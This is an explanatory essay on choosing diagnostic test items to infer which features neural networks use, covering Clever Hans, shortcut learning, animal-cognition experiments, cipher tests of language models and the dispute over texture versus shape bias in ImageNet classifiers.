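# How the choice of test tasks shapes the evidence about what a neural network represents

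## What a behavioural test can say about the inside of a network

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans appeared to count, do sums, read, and name the day of the week by tapping a hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years, and a commission that examined the pair in September 1904 found no trick. Comparative psychologists still cite Hans as a warning to rule out other explanations of clever behaviour, and *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) extends the warning to artificial neural networks. A behavioural test measures only a system's inputs and outputs. A horse or a network can therefore pass by relying on something other than what the questions are about, and whether the tester notices depends largely on the choice of tasks.

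*Clever Hans* (1907) describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the horse by changing only whether the questioner knew the answer. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man heard the other's number, so only Hans could have known the total. They then repeated each sum when both men knew the total. Hans got 29 of 31 right when the questioners knew the answer and 3 of 31 when they did not. With cards showing numerals, the figures were 98% of 42 trials and 8% of 49.

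The cue was the questioner's movement. He leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when the taps reached the number he expected, his head jerked up by a barely visible amount. Hans started tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. Von Osten didn't know he was giving a signal. In Pfungst's reconstruction of the lessons, the wooden pins, counting balls and spoken numbers kept changing, and the only constant was the movement just before a correct stop. Von Osten gave carrots for the right number of taps, so Hans could earn them by stopping at the jerk just as reliably as by counting.

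### What training rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. A photograph, for example, enters as a list of pixel values, and the network outputs an answer. The values the units compute between input and output are the network's internal states. A classifier is a network that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" to a photograph. A generative model produces new items that resemble its training data, such as a picture that fits a caption or a text generated one word at a time.

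A training program sets the network's weights. It runs examples through the network, computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The wanted output is the correct label for a classifier, and usually the next word of a real text for a generative model of text. Apart from side terms such as a penalty on large weights, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, whatever happens between input and output.

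*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a classifier can rely on any property that separates the labels in the data, without learning how that property relates to the rest of the object. A generative model has to produce every part of the image, so it can't rely on a single property in quite the same way, but it can still reproduce incidental correlations in the data, such as by drawing grass under every cow.

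### Cows on grass

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows photographs of cows on an alpine pasture beside photographs of cows on a beach. Most photographs of cows are taken on grass, so a network can pick out the cow pictures in an ordinary collection by the outline of the animal or by the green around it.

The cow's outline and the grass behind it are both features, meaning properties of the input that a network can compute and respond to. The outline is the core feature, the property that the task is meant to be about. The grass is a proxy feature, or shortcut, which correlates with the core feature in the training data and can stand in for it there. Which feature is core depends on what the network is for. For a surveyor mapping pasture from the same photographs, the grass is the core feature and the cow is the proxy.

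The usual way to check a classifier is to set aside some of the collected photographs at random before training and test on those. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that its items come from the same source, and were collected in the same way, as the training data. It can reveal that a network has merely memorised its examples, but not that it uses the grass rule, because the photographs set aside show cows on grass too. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy collection of white stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort this collection perfectly by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, and more pictures of the same kind would not show which rule it uses. Shuffling the positions makes the position rule fail but not the pixel-count rule,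 and varying the sizes does the reverse, so each change to the task tests for one particular alternative to shape.

Real collections are less tidy, which makes the problem easier to miss. Suppose that 95% of the cow pictures show grass and 95% of the other pictures do not. A network that relies only on grass scores 95%. A network that relies on the outline also scores 95% if it misclassifies one picture in twenty because of fog or bad light. Only by checking which pictures each network got wrong would we see that the first network's errors are exactly the cow pictures without grass and the other pictures with it.

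| Photograph | Answer from the outline alone | Answer from the grass alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Car in a street | not a cow | not a cow |
| Cow on a beach | cow | not a cow |
| Empty pasture | not a cow | cow |

An in-distribution test contains mostly tasks like those in the top half of the table. The bottom half lists diagnostic tasks, on which rival explanations of a network's success predict different results. One clear failure on a diagnostic task can therefore help distinguish between explanations that fit thousands of correct answers in the top half equally well.

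Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, turn the same idea into a formal definition for tasks with two labels. A feature is core if, for any two inputs, its values match exactly when the correct labels match. Shortcuts are measured on pairs of inputs where one feature matches and the other differs. In the first group of pairs, the background differs and the outline does not (a cow on grass, a cow on a beach). In the second, the outline differs and the background does not (a cow on grass, an empty pasture). Each pair scores 1 if the network gives both pictures the same label and 0 if it does not, minus 1 if the correct labels are the same. The scores are averaged within each group, and half the difference between the averages, second minus first, is what Li and colleagues call the shortcut bias. A network that follows the grass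 averages −1 on the first group and +1 on the second, so its bias is 1, the maximum. A network that follows the outline averages 0 on both, so its bias is 0. A network that weighs both features can fall in between. If every cow in the collection stands on grass and nothing else does, both groups are empty and the bias is undefined.

Li and colleagues also prove that if a core feature exists, any network with imperfect accuracy has some shortcut relative to it in this sense. The claim that a network uses a shortcut is therefore nearly uninformative until someone names the feature.

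### Encoded, used, answered correctly

A failure on the beach shows something about the inside of the network, but less than people often infer. Part of the confusion comes from the word "represents". Machine learning researchers use it so freely that, according to *Representation in large language models* (2025), it no longer picks out an especially useful kind of thing. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann treat a network's representation of a feature as the part of its internal activity that the feature's value predicts, whether or not that activity affects the output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the state carry the information, that the system use it, and that the state be able to misrepresent its object.

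*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) orders meanings of "representation" by how much they require. In the loosest sense, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A middle sense also requires the information to be in a format that later steps can use. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. The strictest sense requires that the system actually use the state. The middle sense is the best suited to testing networks. It defines a representation as an internal state that carries information about something and that later steps of the computation can use. This leaves open whether those steps do use it, which is usually the point in dispute.

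Three claims then need keeping apart.

- The network encodes the outline: somebody can read the outline from its internal states, typically with a probe, a small model trained for that purpose.
- The network uses the outline: changing that information inside the network changes the output.
- The network answers correctly: its outputs match the right labels on some set of tasks.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction between representational, mechanistic and behavioural evidence. None of the three claims implies the others. Hans gave correct answers without using the numbers on the cards. A person wearing prism glasses, an example from Baker and colleagues, uses visual information about where a cup is but reaches to one side of it. A network might encode the outline of every cow accurately but base its labels on the grass.

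Researchers disagree somewhat about how much behaviour can reveal about the inside of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) holds that testing outputs on held-out inputs cannot identify the internal mechanism. Baker and colleagues allow that a tester can sometimes infer which features a system uses by varying the stimulus and observing its behaviour. In their example, a frog snaps at a cardboard cutout with the general shape and movement of a worm just as it snaps at a worm, which suggests that its prey detection uses only features the two share. They caution that this inference fails if the frog processes such unnatural objects by a different internal route.

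These positions can be reconciled. If a network labels two photographs differently and they differ only in the background, the background must have affected its internal states and, through them, its output. We can therefore conclude, without examining those states, that the network uses the background, at least on those photographs. The test does not show which units carry the information, what they do with it, or whether or how the network encodes the outline. *Position* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which researchers use behavioural tests to find a pattern and then use internal methods to investigate how the network produces it.

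### The inference in steps

1. State a hypothesis about one feature: "The network uses the animal's outline to decide whether to answer 'cow'." A looser hypothesis, such as "the network understands cows", is compatible with almost any result. A hypothesis about what the network merely encodes is out of reach for a test of this kind.

2. Name a rival that explains the successes so far: "The network uses the grass." The risk is that the true rival occurs to nobody. One of Hans's regular questioners, a Mr. Schillings, tried to disturb the horse with visible movements, got no reaction and took this as a sign that sight played no part. He had tried the wrong movements.

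3. Find a task on which the two predict different results, such as a cow on a beach. The task may change too much, since beach photographs also bring glare and unusual camera angles. It may also change too little. The first blinders that von Osten allowed were so small that in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and the horse got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted these trials as "not seen" would have put his success without sight at about half. With large blinders it was 2 of 35.

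4. Collect the result. A handful of trials can mislead by luck, and a poor score may reflect conditions that have nothing to do with either feature. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, so that nobody could blame a tired or confused horse. For a network the equivalent is to show the same cows, at the same size and in the same light, on grass as well.

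5. Draw a conclusion no wider than the contrast. If the network recognises the cows on grass and misses them on sand, it uses the background or something that changed along with it, unless the new pictures were hard for some unrelated reason. That it has no representation of the outline does not follow. If it recognises them in both places, the grass rule on its own is out, but a rule based on the texture of the hide is not, and two networks can behave alike and still work differently inside. How much either result should move an opinion depends on how probable each explanation made it beforehand.

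Pfungst was more cautious about interpreting failures than successes. He wrote that a failure would show only that Hans depended on some stimulus from the questioner or the surroundings, and that finding out which would take further experiments. He thought a correct answer, however, could come only from reasoning. His own calendar series shows that a correct answer could also have come from a bystander's cues. Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, but the horse's keeper, who was standing by, turned out to know the days in question.

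A test in the opposite direction settled the matter. Pfungst had learned to control the movement of his own head. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. The corresponding test for the cow classifier is to show it a picture of an empty pasture.

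## Choosing tasks on which rival explanations disagree

A tester with an exact claim can find more tasks like the cow on a beach by first listing all the proxies that the training data would have rewarded just as well. The tester can then work out what a network relying on each proxy would answer and keep the tasks on which the answers differ.

Suppose a network sorts handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest, and in its training data most low digits are red and most high ones are green. We might claim that the network uses the digit's shape, but colour is the obvious alternative. A green 3 can distinguish the two explanations, because a network relying on shape would classify it as low and one relying on colour would classify it as high. Using such coloured digits, Li and colleagues found that a network learned to use colour early in training and relied mainly on the digit only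 later, so a precise claim must also specify which version of the network it describes.

A conflict item is a task, like the green 3, on which the core feature and a proxy point to different answers. With photographs, it may be an image of one animal's outline filled with another's skin. For a network that reads lists of game moves, it may be a pair of similar-looking lists that lead to different positions.

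An experiment on kea, mountain parrots from New Zealand, shows how a tester can use such a list of rivals to choose tasks. In *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) tested the claim that kea go by the proportion of rewarding tokens in a jar. Six birds watched an experimenter draw a token from each of two jars containing rewarding and unrewarding tokens, then chose one of the experimenter's closed hands. The rival explanations were two cruder rules: pick the jar with the most rewarding tokens, or avoid the jar with the most unrewarding ones. All three rules favor the same jar in the first pair. In each of the other two pairs, a bird following one of the cruder rules could only guess.

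| Rewarding + unrewarding tokens, jar A against jar B | Best proportion | Most rewarding | Fewest unrewarding | Rewarding minus unrewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 20 against 20 + 100 | A | A | A | A |
| 20 + 4 against 20 + 100 | A | guess | A | A |
| 57 + 63 against 3 + 63 | A | A | guess | A |

Within their first 20 trials, three of the six birds reliably chose jar A in the first condition, four in the second and all six in the third. These results count against both crude rules, but not against the rule in the last column, because a bird that subtracted the unrewarding tokens from the rewarding ones would also choose jar A every time. To distinguish that rule from the proportion rule, a test could offer a jar with 3 rewarding tokens and 1 unrewarding one alongside a jar with 60 rewarding and 40 unrewarding.

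In their *Addendum* (2020), Bastos and Taylor acknowledged another rival explanation, that the birds might have seen the tokens between the experimenter's fingers. Both hands were visible on the video for 432 of the 720 trials. Three coders checked those trials frame by frame and found 10 in which a bird might have seen the colour.

### How much one answer is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The numbers in the following example are invented.

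Suppose a network relying on the outline and a network relying on the grass would each label 95% of ordinary photographs correctly. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is then 0.95/0.95 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.05/0.05 = 1 for a wrong one, so neither answer favors one explanation over the other. Even a thousand answers wouldn't, because their ratios would still multiply to 1.

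If the outline network gets 90% of photographs of cows on beaches right and the grass network gets 10% right, a failure has probability 0.1 for the outline network and 0.9 for the grass network. One failure therefore favours the grass explanation by 9 to 1, and one success favours the outline explanation by the same ratio. The tester multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new ones. A tester who first thought the outline explanation four times as likely as the grass explanation should, after one failure, favour the grass explanation by 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

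Conflict items give stronger evidence than items on which the rival explanation predicts chance performance, as the crude rules do in the kea experiment. If a network using the proxy feature gets 50% right by guessing and one using the core feature still gets 90%, a correct answer favours the core feature by only 1.8 to 1.

Bastos and Taylor reported a ratio of this kind, a Bayes factor, for each bird. It compares guessing with having some preference, treating every possible success rate under a preference as equally likely beforehand. In 20 trials, 12 correct choices give 0.40, which slightly favours guessing, while 14 give 1.29, 15 give 3.22, 16 give 10.31 and 19 give about 2,500. Their threshold was 3, so some of the birds that didn't pass were only one correct choice short.

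Failures on different beach photographs often aren't independent, even once we know which feature the network uses. If they were, three failures would favour the grass by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. But the outline network's 10% failure rate might come entirely from glare, and a network that fails on one beach photograph because of glare might fail on all of them. Then one outline network in ten fails on every beach photograph and the rest fail on none. If nine in ten grass networks also fail on every one and the rest fail on none, three failures, or three hundred, favour the grass by the same 9 to 1 as one failure.

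Most real items fall between these extremes. Pictures of a cow on a beach, a cow in a barn and a cow on snow therefore give more evidence than pictures of three cows on the same beach, because a problem with one picture is less likely to affect the others. The ratio also compares only two explanations and leaves out any third, such as that the network relies on the texture of the hide.

### Why random sampling misses the conflicts

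Suppose 1% of the photographs in a large collection are conflict items. A random sample of 100 photographs contains none of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A sample of 300 contains none about 5% of the time and three on average, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Collecting 30 by random sampling would take about 3,000 photographs, and the tester would still have to pick out those 30, because they would barely affect an average over the whole sample.

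A network that followed the grass perfectly would score 99% on this collection. With the lower figures used above (95% on ordinary photographs, 10% on conflict items), the grass network would average 94.2% and the outline network 95.0%. That gap would be hard to detect in a test of 1,000 photographs, where chance alone typically shifts a score by about 0.7 percentage points.

The problem gets worse as networks improve. If two classifiers each label 99% of a test set correctly, they can disagree on at most 2% of it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, add that the more accurate of two networks may be the less human-like one. They imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. A more human-like network that ignored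 those traces might score lower.

Conflict items can be much rarer than 1%. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models calculate Fahrenheit temperatures or remember them, using only Celsius values above 500 that were not multiples of ten. In a sample of web text, that rule excluded 99.8% of the examples that gave a temperature on both scales. Three hundred examples drawn at random from such text would include no suitable one about 55% of the time. Testers therefore have to search for conflict items deliberately, and there are at least three ways to do so.

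### Reasoning from what training rewards

Using exams and psychological tests made for people saves work, but *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that these tests rest on assumptions about human test-takers that fail for systems with a very different capacity for memorising. McCoy and colleagues instead choose tasks by considering how the model was trained. A language model learns to predict the next word of internet text, so it should do better on tasks that often appear in such text. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if probability has no bearing on which answer is correct.

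Shift ciphers can help test whether a system has learned a procedure or relies on familiarity. These ciphers move every letter of a message forward by a fixed number of places, so a shift of 1 turns "how" into "ipx". A system that had learned the procedure should manage any shift, though it might find small ones slightly easier. But web text mostly uses shifts of 1 (the simplest illustration), 3 (Julius Caesar's) and 13 (the convention for hiding spoilers in online forums), so a system that relies on familiarity should do well on those three and badly on the rest.

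McCoy and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same 100 news sentences encoded with each of the 25 shifts, each time naming the shift and showing an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and under 3% with every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text they counted. They suggest that its training data may have had a different mix of documents.

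The prediction about likely answers comes from Bayes' rule, by which the best output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how common the output is in general. In a cipher only one sentence fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly can't rule out every other sentence, and it tends to produce the most common of those that remain. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the models should behave as if they computed these two factors, not that they actually compute them. To test the effect of the second factor, they kept the shift at 13 and made the answers less likely, first by replacing words in the news sentences with improbable ones of the same length, then by shuffling the words as well. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on the original sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones.

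These are old models, and later ones do much better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work with OpenAI's o1, a model trained on reasoning problems that works through a long chain of steps before it answers. o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. With a shift of 13, its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable.

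o1 no longer seemed to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, but only because the items had become too easy. If both explanations predict a score near 100%, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 again. On harder items, such as lists of words that all begin with "i", o1 was better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. The number of tokens, or pieces of text, that o1 produced while reaching an answer gave a second measure of difficulty. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, but it needed far more tokens for the second letters.

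A model that performs poorly on the rare shifts may still be able to handle them. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that automatically written instructions improve performance more on the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explain what to do when a letter wraps around the end of the alphabet.

A tester can also remove everything the core feature could contribute and see what remains. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small models from Google and Meta which shift had produced a string of random letters. Nothing in the string favours any shift, so a system with no preferences would spread its answers evenly over the 26 possibilities. Every model clearly favoured some shifts, and which ones varied between models. The test doesn't show whether a model favours a shift because it knows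 the cipher or just because the number is familiar.

### Building inputs on which models disagree

People who reason from how a network was trained can find only the proxies they think of. Golan and colleagues instead used a computer to search for cases where rival explanations disagree. They wanted to find out which image classifiers see as people do, so people were the system being tested and the classifiers were the rival explanations.

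The search begins with an image of random noise and two networks, A and B. A program adjusts the pixels step by step so that A becomes confident of a 7 and B of a 3. The quantity it raises is

min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A assigns to there being a 7 in the image. Because the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only if A sees a 7 and no 3 while B sees a 3 and no 7. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75. Whatever a person then sees in such an image, at least one of the networks has it wrong. Ideally, they say, one would choose the images expected to reduce the uncertainty about the rival models the most, but that is hard to compute for large networks.

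In the first experiment, 30 people viewed 720 images designed to make two of nine digit classifiers disagree, 20 for each pair, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They rated how likely each digit was to be present. Across all the images, the network that best predicted their ratings had a separate generative model of each digit and chose the digit whose model best accounted for the image. Most networks that had learned only to label digits did much worse, and the images designed to make two of these networks disagree were usually unrecognizable to people. On the 100 ordinary digits alone, however, the label-only networks predicted people's ratings better than the generative one did.

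A second experiment gave similar results. It compared seven classifiers of small photographs with the ratings of 60 people, using 420 images built by the search and 60 ordinary photographs. A network with partly generative training did best overall, while one trained only to label images did best on the ordinary photographs. Most of the images in both experiments came from the search, so the overall ranking depends heavily on the decision to use so many of them. Since the ranking changes between the two kinds of image, neither winner can be a full account of how people recognise things. None of the networks predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

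To test a cow classifier in this way, one could train one network on animals cut out of their backgrounds and another on backgrounds with the animals removed, search for images on which the two networks give different answers, and check which network's answers the classifier's match. The search would find these images without anyone having to think of a case such as a cow on a beach. But it needs a working network for every rival explanation, and the images may be so odd that the classifier processes them differently from photographs. Baker and colleagues raise this worry about frogs and cardboard worms.

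### Looking for characteristic errors

Comparative psychologists have long had to interpret behaviour that several mental processes could produce. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) contrast success testing, which means checking whether an animal or machine solves a problem, with signature testing, which means checking for the errors, biases and limits expected from a particular way of solving it.

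New Caledonian crows that have learned to release food by pushing down a platform with their beaks will sometimes drop stones on it when a tube puts it out of reach. They may understand that the platform needs force, or they may just be trying to recreate the contact between beak and platform. Both explanations predict stone dropping. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, distinguished between them using 15-gram blocks, which collapse the platform, and 1-gram blocks, which don't. Only the first explanation predicts that crows will prefer the heavy blocks.

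Twelve crows each pushed the platform 30 times and then found the tube in place, with five heavy and five light blocks around it. Only two dropped any blocks. One dropped a single light block and gave up, and the other dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones over ten trials.

This result can be read as indifference to weight only if the crows could tell the blocks apart and had no prior preference for the light ones. In an earlier test, where they pulled blocks out of tubes to reach food, the twelve birds chose the light blocks in 128 of 240 trials, close to half. Neilands and colleagues later trained the other eleven birds to drop stones, and those birds then picked the heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials.

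The crow that kept dropping blocks did so 34 times. If a crow that understood force would choose heavy blocks as often as the trained birds did, those drops favour indifference to weight over understanding by about 500 billion to one. This calculation treats the drops as independent, but all 34 came from one bird with one set of habits, so they are strong evidence about her and much weaker evidence about crows in general.

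### If you look for failures, you will find some

A network that gets 95% of its answers right will make at least one mistake in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. A tester who keeps trying odd pictures until the network gets one wrong therefore learns almost nothing, because every explanation predicts a mistake somewhere. McCoy and colleagues openly say they chose tasks they expected to go badly, because they couldn't find out what makes errors more frequent if there were none. They claim only that some things are harder for a model than others, not that a model is incapable of something.

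A conflict item needs to be compared with an item that is equally hard in every other way. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, which is not a known conversion. GPT-4 got 33% of the first kind right and none of the second. However, the two formulas give different answers for the same input, and the Fahrenheit answers may have been more common numbers. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the test with inputs chosen to make the answers identical, and GPT-4 scored 44% on the Fahrenheit formula and zero on the other.

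A control can also be a case where an explanation predicts no difference. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. This gap could arise because web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as the reverse, or because sorting backwards is simply harder. If sorting backwards were simply harder, GPT-4 should show the same gap when sorting numbers. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, so the frequency explanation predicts no gap there, and GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

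A control that matches the test items in one respect can still leave a rival explanation open. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models conclude from "was building a house" that the person built it, even when the text says that a storm destroyed the frame. Most of the seven models did badly on these items but well on interrupted activities such as running, where "was running" does imply "ran". This rules out a general confusion about interruptions, but a model that always accepted the conclusion would produce the same pattern.

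The other safeguard is to fix the predictions before collecting any answers. If a tester tries 20 unrelated kinds of unusual picture and reports any result that chance alone would produce one time in 20, the tester will have something to report 64% of the time even when there is no real effect. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychological experiments, lists 39 patterns known from human behaviour, with a statistical test for each. Its task specifications also record in advance whether a pattern is a capacity, so that an agent without it performs worse, or a bias that an agent may reasonably lack. This prevents testers from choosing the classification after they see that a pattern is missing.

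A prediction is most informative when it specifies which wrong answer a model will give. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their news sentences so that the result was grammatical but odd, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and encoded the sentences using the cipher with a shift of 13. A model that was merely bad at ciphers could make many different errors, but they predicted that the models would restore the more likely word. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the more likely word ("own" in this example) more often than the correct one.

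## Testing an image classifier for shape, texture and colour

The texture of the hide, like the grass, is a proxy that a cow classifier could use instead of the outline. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether image classifiers do rely on texture. Several careful experiments on much the same networks have produced different results, mostly because they used different tasks.

Most of the networks in the dispute are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image and combine the results over larger and larger areas. They usually learn from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Every experiment includes ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN from 2015.

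### An elephant's skin on a cat

The usual account was once that CNNs assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested that account against the idea that texture matters more. They first removed information from photographs of objects. Networks and people recognised greyscale versions equally well, but the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. The networks may have needed texture, or they may have done badly on anything that looked very different from the photographs they were trained on.

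They therefore built conflict items that looked more like photographs. They used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, giving a cat, for example, the skin of an elephant. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories, they made 1,280 hybrids, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks labelled correctly, so a network that missed the cat in a hybrid had recognised it in the original picture.

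Ten people saw each hybrid for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right answer. The score, known as shape bias, is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out, as do the 80 hybrids whose shape and texture came from the same category.

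People scored 95.9% for shape bias. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks chose the texture more often than the shape. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias even though the experimenters had told them to ignore the shape and report the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues traced the networks' behaviour to the training data. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested BagNets, which are ResNets modified to use only small squares of the image, without information about how distant parts fit together. When the squares were 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five labels included the right one for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. This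 suggests that a network can do well on ordinary ImageNet by learning small local patterns.

The conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, but not whether the network needs that cue. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points if the texture fits and 2 points if the shape fits, and names the class with the most points as long as that class has at least 2. It follows the texture on every hybrid, so its shape bias is zero. But if we remove the texture from ordinary photographs, the 2 points for shape are still enough, and the network loses no accuracy. If the minimum were 5 points, the network would still label ordinary photographs correctly, but it would fail whenever either cue was missing.

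### Taking one cue away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured that kind of need directly. They also found three faults in the older test. The repainting carried over colour and bits of contour along with the texture, so a network that chose the texture category might have been using the colour or the contour. The texture also covered the background, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

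There is good evidence for the fault involving the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on such hybrids after erasing the texture outside the object. Shape bias rose consistently even though the networks hadn't changed, and by about as much as it rises when a network trains on repainted pictures. The effect of the icons is harder to judge, because Burgert and colleagues used written labels in their experiment but didn't repeat the conflict test with those labels.

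Their removal test weakens one kind of information in an ordinary photograph. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only where their colours are similar, so surfaces become smooth while edges stay fairly sharp. To weaken shape, they cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, or global shape, but leaves large parts such as a head recognisable. A 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts too, which disrupts local shape. To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

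They checked these changes on 800 ImageNet pictures, using two measures of texture (local variation in brightness and the amount of fine detail) and two of shape (how closely the edges and the brightness gradients matched the original's). An untouched picture scores 1 on each. The filter reduced the texture measures to 0.55 and 0.49 and the shape measures to 0.74 and 0.86. Shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left both texture measures at 1 and reduced the shape measures to 0.21 and 0.15.

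Twenty people and twelve networks then classified 800 pictures in 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each picture. The results below give accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network that learned by matching pictures with their captions.

| | Texture removed | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
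| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The heavy reliance on local shape isn't built into the design either. With modern training, which runs for longer and alters the training pictures more, the same ResNet-50 design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was suppressed.

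Part of this disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture any region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, and for manufactured objects they used pictures of clutter, such as many bottles side by side. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. A single bottle in the clutter is therefore part of a texture under the older definition but a local shape under the newer one. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks in the conflict test may have been following local shape. The two experiments hardly conflict on the overall outline, because the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the outline was broken up.

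The 28% figure also needs some care because shuffling creates hard edges between the squares, and these may themselves lower a network's accuracy. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only the edges onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling, so the lines could account for about half of the drop, though they also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, scored 91% with the lines and 35% with shuffling, so most of its drop clearly came from losing the arrangement of the squares.

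The choice of pictures matters too. Most of the 800 were pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the greatest confidence, and such pictures may contain several good cues at once. When Burgert and colleagues ran a similar test over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the classes, but the loss from removing texture was nearly twice as large as in the 16-category test. Telling dog breeds apart presumably takes more surface detail than telling a dog from a car.

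They also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical images and on aerial photographs. Removing colour harmed most of the medical classifiers more than removing shape or texture did, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue. Removing texture harmed the aerial classifiers much more than the others, and fields and residential areas look like textures from above. So how much a CNN relies on texture depends on the kind of images it is trained to classify, even when the design is the same.

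### Was as much taken away each time?

The losses compared in a removal test depend on how much useful information each alteration destroyed, as well as on how much the network needed that information. By the measures above, the bilateral filter left half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a quarter of the shape. Shuffling might have caused the larger loss simply because it destroyed a larger share of the shape than the filter did of the texture.

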